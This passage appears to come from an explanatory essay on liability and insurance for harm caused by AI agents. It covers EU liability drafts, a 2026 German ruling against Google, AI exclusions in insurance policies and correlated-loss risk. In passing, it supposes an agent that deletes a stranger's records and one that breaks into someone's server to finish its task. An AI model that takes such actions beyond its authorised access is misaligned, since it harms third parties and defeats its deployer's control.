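This draft treats AI much as the common law treats animals, with a strict rule for a list of dangerous kinds and a milder one for the rest. It also solves the problem of two keepers by making both operators jointly liable. But only the Commission can propose such a law, and it chose the fault-based directive instead. The list could also become outdated as agents change. The gym agent would almost certainly not have been on the list, so Andrew could have avoided liability by proving that he had taken proper care.

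The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that members of the European Parliament have complained of gaps in the law, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who drafted the 2020 resolution. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act is sufficient. Since August 2, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The fines may prevent harm but do not compensate victims.

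National courts can still make companies responsible for their own AI. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false information in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves and called the summaries an expression of Google's business activities, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The case did not concern an agent's actions, and because Google was both developer and deployer, it does not show how a court would divide liability between two companies.

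### What insurers cover

A right to damages is worth little if the deployer has neither assets nor insurance. Ordinary business liability policies cover injury and damage to tangible property. The standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it might not cover a stranger's records deleted by an agent, even if the policy has no AI exclusion. Cyber and professional liability policies are more likely to cover that loss, depending on their wording.

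Some insurers have explicitly excluded AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those covering directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion.

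Insurers' main worry is that one flaw could harm many customers at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single provider's mistake. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the total will rarely be far from that figure. If all the deployers use the same model and a flaw causes all of them to have an accident once in a century, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the bad year. Dog-bite insurers don't have this problem, because dog bites happen independently of one another.

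Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, tests agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. If such insurers charge less for agents that do well in testing, deployers gain from testing even before any accident happens. But a policy that covers a fall in accuracy may not cover the harm done by an agent that completes its task correctly but breaks into someone's server to do it.

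The largest developers also struggle to find enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources gave a lower figure. Either amount would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face many times over, but not a catastrophe costing billions.

Weil has proposed compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, along with punitive damages for incidents that could have been much worse. The European Parliament's draft would have applied a similar insurance requirement to operators and capped compensation, which would have made the risk easier to insure. Where insurers exclude AI, compulsory cover lets them decide who may run an agent. A deployer that could not satisfy an insurer would have to contain its agent better or not run it. This could be useful if insurers judge agents by their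 test results. If they refused all agents of a certain kind, the requirement would work like a ban on a dog breed.
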